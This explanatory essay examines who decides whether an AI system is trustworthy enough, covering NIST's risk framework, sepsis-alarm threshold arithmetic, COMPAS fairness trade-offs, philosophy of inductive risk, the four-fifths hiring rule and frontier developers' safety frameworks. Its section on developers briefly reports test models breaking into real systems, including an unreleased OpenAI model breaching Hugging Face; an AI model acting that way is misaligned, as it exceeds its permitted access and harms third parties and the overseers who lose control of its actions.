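# Who Decides Whether an AI System Is Trustworthy Enough: Human Judgement, Metrics, Thresholds and Responsibility

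## What it means to set a metric and a threshold

Deciding whether an AI system is trustworthy enough to use requires both measurement and judgement. Engineers can run the system on thousands of test cases and count its errors, but someone has to choose which errors to count, decide how many are too many, and answer for the system if those choices turn out badly. That may be the company that built the system, the organisation that bought it, a regulator, an outside auditor, or several of them.

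A common reference point in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. NIST holds that people should use their judgement to set the metrics and thresholds, and that everyone involved shares responsibility for deciding whether and how to use AI. People are more likely to disagree about this position when they try to apply it to a particular system.

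### One alarm, several decisions

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient is developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. The software combines each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results into a score from 0 to 100, and sounds an alarm when the score reaches a set value.

The hospital must first choose the quality it cares about most. It could want an alarm that misses almost nobody, one that nurses believe when it sounds, or one that works as well for older patients as for younger ones. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another.

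Suppose the hospital wants to miss as few septic patients as possible. It needs a metric, a defined way to measure this as a number. Accuracy, the share of patients whom the software classifies correctly, is a poor choice. If 500 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, software that never sounds an alarm is still 95% accurate, because it is right about the other 9,500. Sensitivity, the share of septic patients whom the alarm catches, is closer to what the hospital wants. It still needs a more precise definition, because somebody must decide whether an alarm counts as a catch when it sounds after a physician has already ordered antibiotics.

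The operating threshold is the score at which a running system's output triggers an action, such as sounding the alarm. Here is the same software at three settings.

| Alarm sounds at | Septic patients caught (of 500) | False alarms (among 9,500 others) | Share of alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 425 (85%) | 2,850 | 13% | 70.8% |
| 60 | 300 (60%) | 950 | 24% | 88.5% |
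| 80 | 150 (30%) | 190 | 44% | 94.6% |

The model is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Lowering it from 80 to 40 catches 275 more septic patients but adds 2,660 false alarms, so accuracy falls even though the alarm misses fewer cases of sepsis.

An acceptance threshold is different, though people often confuse the two. It is the value a metric must reach before anyone may release or use the system. If the hospital's safety committee refuses any alarm with a sensitivity below 80%, only the setting of 40 passes, and at that setting nurses get nearly seven false alarms for every real one. If the committee also requires at least one alarm in five to be real, none of the three settings passes, and someone has to relax a limit, look for a better product or do without.

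Different people can easily make these choices without meeting. The company that developed the software picks the metric for its brochure, and may well choose one that does not depend on the operating threshold, such as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. AUC is useful for comparing products, but a ward manager cannot use it to work out how often the alarm will sound. The committee approves the alarm at a threshold of 40. After a week of frequent alarms, the head nurse has the technicians raise the threshold to 60. Sensitivity drops to 60%, and the hospital is now using an alarm that its committee would have rejected.

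Two other kinds of threshold come up mostly in debates about general-purpose models, which have no single job to score. A risk threshold is defined by the probability and severity of harm, for instance no more than one avoidable death in 100,000 admissions. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and is used as a proxy for risk when nobody can estimate the risk well. For example, a developer might decide that a chatbot able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus needs stronger safeguards before release. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, and who decides.

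### What NIST built

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) scheduled a first draft of the framework for public comment in early 2022 and version 1.0 for early 2023, after a request for information and a three-day workshop in 2021. NIST kept to this timetable and released the framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, so a hospital or software company can follow all, some or none of it, though other laws may still impose duties on it.

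In its vocabulary, an AI actor is any person or organisation with a part in an AI system's life cycle, including designers, developers, testers, users, the people the system affects, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and covers all the checking of a system before and after deployment.

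The framework's chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has a list of seven trustworthiness characteristics, the qualities by which NIST would have people judge an AI system:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps
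- accountable and transparent: outsiders can find out about the system and who made the decisions behind it
- explainable and interpretable: people can make sense of its workings and its output
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair: the people responsible for it keep harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities. For the sepsis alarm, that means detecting sepsis in this hospital's patients and continuing to do so month after month. An alarm that cannot do this is useless, however private and secure it is. Accountability and transparency apply to all the others, because outsiders struggle to tell whether an opaque system has the other qualities. NIST also separates explainability from interpretability. Explainability concerns how a system reached its output, while interpretability, which a nurse mostly needs, concerns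 what the output means to the person using it.

Some of these are easy to express as numbers. Anyone with the records can calculate sensitivity separately for patients over and under 70, which gives at least a partial measure of fairness. It is only partial because, as NIST warns, a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it. How to express accountability as a number is much less obvious. NIST's *Measure*, the testing section of a companion playbook, advises organisations to record how they selected their metrics, including those they considered and did not use, and which characteristics they will not measure, and why. It also advises them to define acceptable limits for the system's performance and plan what to do when the system goes outside them. A hospital that followed this advice would have a record showing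 that it considered accuracy, saw that an alarm that never sounds scores 95%, and chose another metric. It would also have noticed the head nurse's change by comparing performance before and after deployment, as NIST recommends.

### Four statements about judgement

In the chapter's best-known statement on who decides, NIST says that "human judgment should be employed" in choosing both the metrics for each characteristic and "the precise threshold values". It supplies no thresholds. For accuracy, it suggests considering false positive and false negative rates, asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and adds that some failures do more harm than others. So the hospital should look at both missed patients and false alarms. A missed patient is probably worse, but the hospital has to work out how much worse. NIST explains that analysis can show that a trade-off exists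 and how large it is, but the right way to settle it depends on the values at play. Whoever settles it should do so transparently and give reasons that others can examine.

In a 2022 draft of the chapter, which the document-sharing site Issuu hosts as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, NIST wrote that human judgement "must" be employed, where the current version has "should". Writers of standards generally use "must" or "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an organisation that let software pick its thresholds automatically would have broken a rule of the draft but now only ignores a recommendation. The difference is small because the document is voluntary, and even a "must" binds only those who want to claim that they follow it. NIST also loosened neighbouring sentences, changing "always" to "usually" in one about whether trade-offs are involved, so the new wording was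 probably part of a general softening rather than a change of mind about human judgement in particular.

Another edit in the same passage, which may matter more to anyone setting thresholds, changed the description of trustworthiness from "greater than the sum of its parts" in the draft to "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" in the final text. If the weakest characteristic determines trustworthiness, a hospital cannot approve a system based on its average score. An alarm with excellent sensitivity but poor protection of patient records would fail, so every characteristic that applies to the alarm needs its own acceptance threshold.

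NIST makes a modest claim about subject matter experts, people with deep knowledge of the field in which a system will work. They "can assist in the evaluation of TEVV findings" and can work with product and deployment teams to fit the tests to the conditions of use. In the sepsis case, an infectious disease physician might see that the developer tested the software only on intensive care patients, who have blood tests several times a day, while the hospital means to use it on general wards, where tests are rarer. The sensitivity figure would be correct for intensive care but would not describe how the software performs on the general wards. The physician could also say how many hours of warning make a difference to treatment, which would set one of the test's parameters.

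That is help with reading and designing tests, and it gives the physician no say in the result. The playbook is weaker still, since it has organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", that is, according to how much risk the organisation is ready to bear. This is a bit circular, because a hospital willing to take large risks then has the least reason to consult the people most likely to object to them. The 2022 draft also cautioned against relying too heavily on experts, who are often given responsibility for oversight although their knowledge is of their own domain and they cannot necessarily govern a system they did not help develop.

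The third statement is that a designer or developer may perceive the characteristics differently from the deployer. To the developer, "reliable" may mean that the software's AUC holds steady across five test hospitals. The nurse in charge of a night shift may call an alarm reliable if it is worth responding to. Both uses of the word are correct, and NIST attributes the difference to the actor's role in the system's lifecycle, which suggests that it would persist even if both people had read the same test report.

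The last of the four concerns a decision that comes before any threshold. NIST makes it "the joint responsibility of all AI actors" to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a purpose, and how to use it responsibly. The hospital might do better with two more nurses, or with a rule that somebody examines every feverish patient every two hours, and no metric for the alarm can show whether it would. The decision to commission or deploy a system should then rest on a contextual assessment of its characteristics and the relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits. A broad set of interested parties should inform that decision. The sentence on joint responsibility is identical in the 2022 draft.

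### Whose judgement counts

Together, the four statements are a fairly good account of whom to listen to, but they contain no rule for what happens when those people disagree. "Human judgment should be employed" rules out leaving the matter to a formula, but leaves open whether the human works for the developer, the hospital or a health ministry. Suppose the developer considers a sensitivity of 60% good enough, the physician wants 85%, and the nurses say they will switch off any system whose alarms are false six times out of seven. All of them are exercising human judgement, so the hospital could go with any of the three and still be following the framework.

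Joint responsibility has a similar gap. Taken literally, it includes the patient, who is an AI actor because the alarm affects her. She has probably never heard of the alarm and is in no position to decide whether the hospital should use the software. The company that sells the software and the committee that buys it can fulfil that responsibility, but NIST does not divide it between them. When everyone is responsible for the whole decision, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked the software.

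It seems reasonable that NIST did not specify who decides. It wrote one document for hospitals, banks, police forces and software companies, which have very different chains of command, and it has no power to overrule any of them. A fixed answer would have been wrong in many settings and unenforceable in the rest. But an organisation with a real disagreement has to look elsewhere for a way to settle it.

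### The successor draft

NIST calls the framework a living document and has been revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of the four statements mentions those subjects, although the sentence after the one on experts recommends more "breadth and diversity of input".

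On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. The initials changed because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, the subject of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order directs all executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.

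A few weeks before the draft came out, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still listed clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work. The bulletin reported on a May meeting where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed what to do when AI systems fail or are attacked. Handling an incident is a narrower matter than approving a system, but it involves the same parties among whom NIST did not divide responsibility in 2023.

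## Why test results cannot set their own thresholds

Even with better tests and more data, organisations would still need to follow NIST's advice to use human judgement. A threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as how often it happens, and a test only counts the mistakes. A similar problem comes up in the choice of metric and, according to some philosophers, whenever anyone accepts a claim on incomplete evidence. The points about thresholds and metrics are close to arithmetic, while the philosophical one is more contested.

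### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the sepsis software gives each patient a probability of sepsis instead of a score from 0 to 100, and for one patient that probability is 20%. If the alarm sounds, there is an 80% chance that it is false, in which case it wastes a nurse's time and perhaps leads to antibiotics that the patient does not need. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance of a miss. Write q for the probability of sepsis, C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of q × C_FN. The alarm should sound when silence would cost at least as much:

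q × C_FN ≥ (1 − q) × C_FP

Solving for q gives the threshold:

q ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the alarm does not sound for this patient. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the alarm sounds. Two hospitals could get the same 20% estimate from the same software for the same patient and make opposite decisions, without either misreading the data.

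The rule is a simple case of what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion. Under this criterion, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Jeffrey points out that only ratios matter, so the hospital has to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, but does not have to put a price on a life.

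The same reasoning applies to the hospital alarm's three settings, even though they are scores, not probabilities. At 40, the alarm misses 75 septic patients and gives 2,850 false alarms. At 60, it misses 200 and gives 950 false alarms, and at 80, it misses 350 and gives 190. The table shows the total harm from these mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of one miss | Alarm at 40 | Alarm at 60 | Alarm at 80 | Cheapest setting |
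|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 2,925 | 1,150 | 540 | 80 |
| 9 false alarms | 3,525 | 2,750 | 3,340 | 60 |
| 20 false alarms | 4,350 | 4,950 | 7,190 | 40 |

Which of the three settings is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The best setting changes when a miss is about 5 times as bad, and again at about 15 times. If the two mistakes are equally bad, an alarm that never sounds beats all three settings, with a total of 500 mistakes. Such an alarm also scores well on accuracy, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Anyone who picks accuracy as the metric is therefore treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

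A hospital that leaves the software at its factory setting is still choosing a threshold. A threshold of 20% makes sense only if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so a hospital that keeps it is acting as if that were true.

Researchers can measure the costs of errors to some extent. They can time how long a nurse takes to deal with a false alarm, and estimate how much an hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death. But someone still has to weigh nurses' minutes against deaths, and people who attempt similar comparisons in other fields reach very different answers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, reports estimates that a miss costs anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. In the formula, those ratios give thresholds of about 28% and 6%. A defendant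 with a 15% chance of reoffending would be classed as high risk under the 6% threshold but low risk under the 28% threshold.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula requires a probability that people have reason to believe. Jeffrey acknowledges that, according to the leading school of statistics at the time, there is often no such probability. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule for these cases, which is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case risk. It does not require prior probabilities, but it still requires a measure of how bad each mistake would be. Jeffrey considers the rule very pessimistic as a general policy, though sensible in some situations, and says that nobody has explained which ones. So when there is no good probability, people have to decide how cautious to be as well as how much each mistake matters. This is probably usual for a new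 general-purpose model, because the feared harm may never have happened.

### Choosing what to equalise

The consequences of errors can settle the threshold only after someone has chosen a metric, and reasonable metrics can conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, the company Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that both findings were correct and that they were linked.

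The explanation is an identity that links four quantities within any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk score.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk score anyway.

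The identity follows from these definitions, so it holds for any software, however well built. Suppose the software scores two groups of 1,000 people each, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the software flags 400 of them. Since 80% of high-risk scores are correct, it also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B the base rate is 20%. The software flags 160 of the 200 people who reoffend and 40 of the 800 who do not, a false positive rate of 5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk score in group A as in group B, although the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

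It is possible to remove this gap, but only by opening another one.

| Equal in both groups | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 80%, FNR of 20% | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| FPR of 20%, FNR of 20% | Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |
| PPV of 80%, FPR of 5% | False negative rate | 80% | 20% |

There are reasons to want each kind of equality. A judge would like "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is equality of PPV. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate. People who worry about crimes by released defendants care about the false negative rate. In the last row, the software achieves equality by missing four out of five reoffenders in group A. Few people would want that, but the identity gives no reason to rule it out.

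All three equalities can hold together only if the base rates are the same or the software makes no mistakes, and neither is true of COMPAS. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Some critics said that ProPublica had counted people as high risk at too low a score, 4 on a scale of 10, and that 7 would be more suitable. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remains at 7. She adds that a cutoff that high produces error rates that fit poorly with the evidence that misses are the more serious mistake.

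A hospital or court could also settle for rough equality on every measure. The identity rules out only exact equality, and when base rates are close, the gaps may be small enough to accept. This is reasonable, but someone must then set another threshold for how large a gap is too large.

Which equality matters most also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which low-risk defendants get the minimum sentence and high-risk defendants the maximum. The average sentences of two groups then differ by the gap between the minimum and maximum, multiplied by the difference in how often each group gets a high score. If the maximum is 24 months longer than the minimum, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.6 months more than their counterparts in group B. In other programmes, a high score brings help. The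 US federal courts use a different instrument to decide how to supervise people after conviction, aiming to reduce their risk. A higher false positive rate there could mean extra support for people who did not need it, which is wasteful but much less worrying. A developer who sells to both kinds of customer cannot know which metric to optimise without asking how they will use the scores.

Chouldechova notes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The table lists three fairness metrics, but Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) report in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that more than 70 are available. They also warn that any metric is at best a proxy for the quality people care about.

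### How much evidence is enough

A tester might accept all this and still argue that the value judgements belong to other people. On this view, testers only find out whether a claim about the software is true, which they can do without value judgements, and others decide whether to sentence someone or sound an alarm.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence alone cannot determine how strong the evidence must be. Scientists, he noted, accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be surer before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles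 has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

Suppose a tester has to say whether the sepsis alarm catches at least 80% of septic patients. It caught 85 of the 100 in the test. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. The tester can write "pass", or ask for another 400 patients and delay the alarm by a year. On Rudner's view, the tester cannot choose without some idea of how a wrong pass and a year without the alarm would each affect patients. If that is right, a hospital that wants a simple pass or fail should tell its testers how much each mistake matters, or they will decide by their own values or habits.

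Jeffrey's paper replies to this argument. He agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose that tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That may be good enough for a veterinarian inoculating a pet monkey, but not for a physician inoculating a child. Whether a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard for everybody does not help, because it is too strict for less demanding uses. The scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

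This is attractive advice for people who test AI systems. The developer of the sepsis software would publish its error rates at every setting, say how uncertain those rates are, and leave each hospital to decide how much each kind of error matters. Jeffrey's point is stronger for products with many uses, especially general-purpose models. A single verdict that a chatbot is "reliable" has to apply both to someone writing a birthday poem and to someone checking the dose of a medicine.

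Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which also takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, which seems a bit quick, since they have to write down some number. He admits that his position needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, would be hard to put into practice, and does not look much like science as we know it (physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities). He allows that these difficulties may be fatal to his own view, but denies that they rescue Rudner's. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that the critics were right about Rudner's argument as he gave it, but that his conclusion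 still holds for people who advise governments, for practical reasons including the form in which they have to report their results.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has a reply to Jeffrey that does not depend on what counts as accepting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she argues that scientists risk error when they choose a method, decide what their data are, and interpret them, long before they have a probability to report. The people who receive the final number never see most of these choices, so they cannot apply their own values to them.

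Her main example is a study of dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. US regulators relied heavily on the results. Robert Squire re-examined the slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Each reading of the same slides gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as "consensus". After their reading, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

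Douglas points out that a pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who treats every borderline growth as cancer will make it look more dangerous. The first mistake endangers the public, and the second costs industry money. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, since any bias would then affect all the groups about equally. Here it could not fully work, because the livers of rats given the two higher doses were visibly damaged, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups.

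This is good evidence that expert readers can disagree about raw data in ways that change policy. It is weaker evidence that values caused the disagreement, because pathologists had also changed how they classified rat liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s. But Douglas's argument does not depend on values having been the cause. She claims that when a call is close and the consequences of a mistake are foreseeable, a responsible scientist ought to consider those consequences. In her view, values help decide how to handle uncertainty but do not count as evidence for a hypothesis.

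Similarly, someone has to decide which patients in the sepsis alarm's test had sepsis. Suppose that 50 of the 500 are borderline, and that at a setting of 40 the alarm catches only 10 of them. If the reviewers count them as septic, sensitivity is 425 out of 500, or 85%. If the reviewers leave them out, it is 415 out of 450, or 92%. A committee that required 90% would reject the alarm in the first case and approve it in the second, and it might never learn that the reviewers had made this choice.

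Jeffrey's division of work between testers and decision-makers can survive this in a modified form. Testers could report the result both ways, 85% and 92%, and let the hospital decide which to use. That works for a few important choices but not for the hundreds of small ones in a large test. For the rest, the decision-makers need to talk to the testers before testing starts about what counts as a case, how many patients to include and which mistakes worry them most.

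### Where familiar numbers come from

Researchers in mature fields often use thresholds set by convention. Statisticians commonly use a 5% significance level, meaning that they accept a one in twenty chance of declaring an effect when there is none. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that lists the usual levels as 5%, 1% and 0.3% and says there is "nothing sacred" about them. They became standard through practice, without rigorous justification. Douglas, writing almost half a century later, observes that researchers mostly get their level from the tradition of their field or from their statistical software. She also reports that US regulators set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer from certain chemicals at one in a million. Toxicologists can estimate whether a chemical exceeds that limit, but their results cannot determine what the limit should be.

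The four-fifths rule for hiring is an example of a threshold that people chose. The rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different races, sexes or ethnic groups. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, or potential discrimination. An employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 70% and fails. If the same employer hired 41 of the women, the ratio would be 82% and the employer would pass.

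*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the 80% figure to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The state published it in guidelines in October 1972, and federal agencies included it in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. Nothing changes abruptly for applicants between 79% and 81%. If the panel had chosen 75% or 90%, employers would now treat that number as the natural one.

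The panel's choice of metric mattered as much as its choice of number. If a test passes 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of pass rates is about 98%, well within the rule. But women fail twice as often as men, so a rule about failure rates would have caught the difference. The ratio is also unstable when the groups are small. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is exactly 80%, and hiring one fewer woman lowers it to 60%.

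AI developers have since taken up the rule. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that many efforts to make algorithms fair cite the rule as a measure of a tool's compliance with anti-discrimination law. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe how a metric based on the rule spread through software toolkits for algorithmic fairness, and the confusion that results when people use it where the original legal terms apply. An engineer using one of these toolkits sees a threshold of 0.8 and has little reason to suspect that it came from a Californian committee's views on employment tests in 1971.

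On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 to rescind the 1978 selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the commission approved the final rule. Employers can still be liable under federal law for practices with a disparate impact, so they still need to decide how large a difference between groups is too large, but they will no longer have an official number to guide them.

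### Good judgement, and whose

None of this shows that people judge well, which is an empirical question. Somebody has to choose how many false alarms a miss is worth, but the same person might say nine today and four next week, and the formula gives a threshold whether the answer was careful or careless. It also doesn't show that a person should decide each case. Once the hospital has settled on a ratio, software can apply it to every patient, probably more consistently than a tired physician would.

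The argument, like NIST, also leaves open who should choose. A developer may fear a lawsuit over a missed case more than false alarms, which cost it very little, and so may prefer a lower threshold than the hospital that pays for the nurses' time. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian can each decide without binding the other. A hospital ward, however, has one alarm for all its patients, who would not all choose the same ratio.

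## The view that developers should set the thresholds

Developers usually set the thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models on everyone else's behalf. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards are good enough for release, and they publish these rules as safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve cover accountability and how the policy will be updated, and eight set conditions for halting development.

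### What only the developer can do

A test for dangerous capabilities is informative only if the testers try as hard as an attacker would. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, with the best available tools attached. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot run such a test. If the chatbot refuses to discuss a virus, the outsider learns that the refusal worked this time, but very little about the model's capabilities.

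Developers can also examine a model long before anyone else sees it, and some dangers arise that early. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A regulator would have struggled to act as quickly, although the test that went wrong was OpenAI's own.

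Developers can also revise their limits quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was revised four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic explains there that in 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. By comparison, the number in the four-fifths rule for hiring, which a Californian panel chose in 1971, stayed the same for over half a century.

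The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, gives the fullest account of why developers use capability thresholds. The simplest alternative is a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. But a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum would use this limit only as a first filter. Risk thresholds are the most direct. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for frontier AI (the most capable models). The Forum considers capability thresholds a workable compromise, since they are closer to the harm than computing power and easier to measure than risk. It also argues that companies should set them in advance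 because decisions about safeguards otherwise become ad hoc.

If capability is what people can measure, it is natural to let whoever measures it best set the thresholds. The Forum makes a narrower claim, that setting risk thresholds involves "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and should include people from across the AI lifecycle. Capability thresholds involve these trade-offs too. A company that decides to add safeguards only once a model can help a novice make a weapon has judged how much extra risk other people should bear, even though it hasn't expressed that judgement as a number.

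### From a named harm to a release decision

OpenAI's framework is probably the easiest to follow step by step, and biological weapons are its clearest example.

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability gets its own thresholds only if it offers a plausible and measurable route to such harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of about 2021. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

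The company then works out how the harm might occur and derives capability thresholds from that. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to people with only a basic technical background who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

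Automated tests then cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, with questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Because the score is not conclusive, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews all the evidence, including how good the tests were. It can ask for more, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help out of the model.

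If the group finds that a model has reached High, OpenAI needs safeguards before releasing it. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard (such as training the model to refuse or checking users' identities), and choose a measure of how well each safeguard must work. The group then judges whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or their delegate makes the decision.

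This process has thresholds for the test scores, the capability and the safeguards. It uses the word "sufficiently" instead of a number to limit how much risk of severe harm may remain at the end, which is what the public would most like to know.

### How three companies differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
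| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they name | An internal governance body |
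| Who can block release | The board and a trust, if the case leans heavily on risks from rivals' models | The board, by reversing the decision | The same internal body, by withholding approval |

The companies disagree on which dangers need a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's list has none specifically for it. Yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, found its models had breached real systems during tests.

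Where Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for the same danger, they set it differently. Both worry that AI might speed up AI research until people can no longer keep track of it. One of Anthropic's two criteria is that the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, models effectively scale up by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Because progress compounds, two years' progress in one would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do research better than human scientists, or if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The same model could therefore cross one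 company's threshold but not the other's.

Anthropic admits that this threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing.

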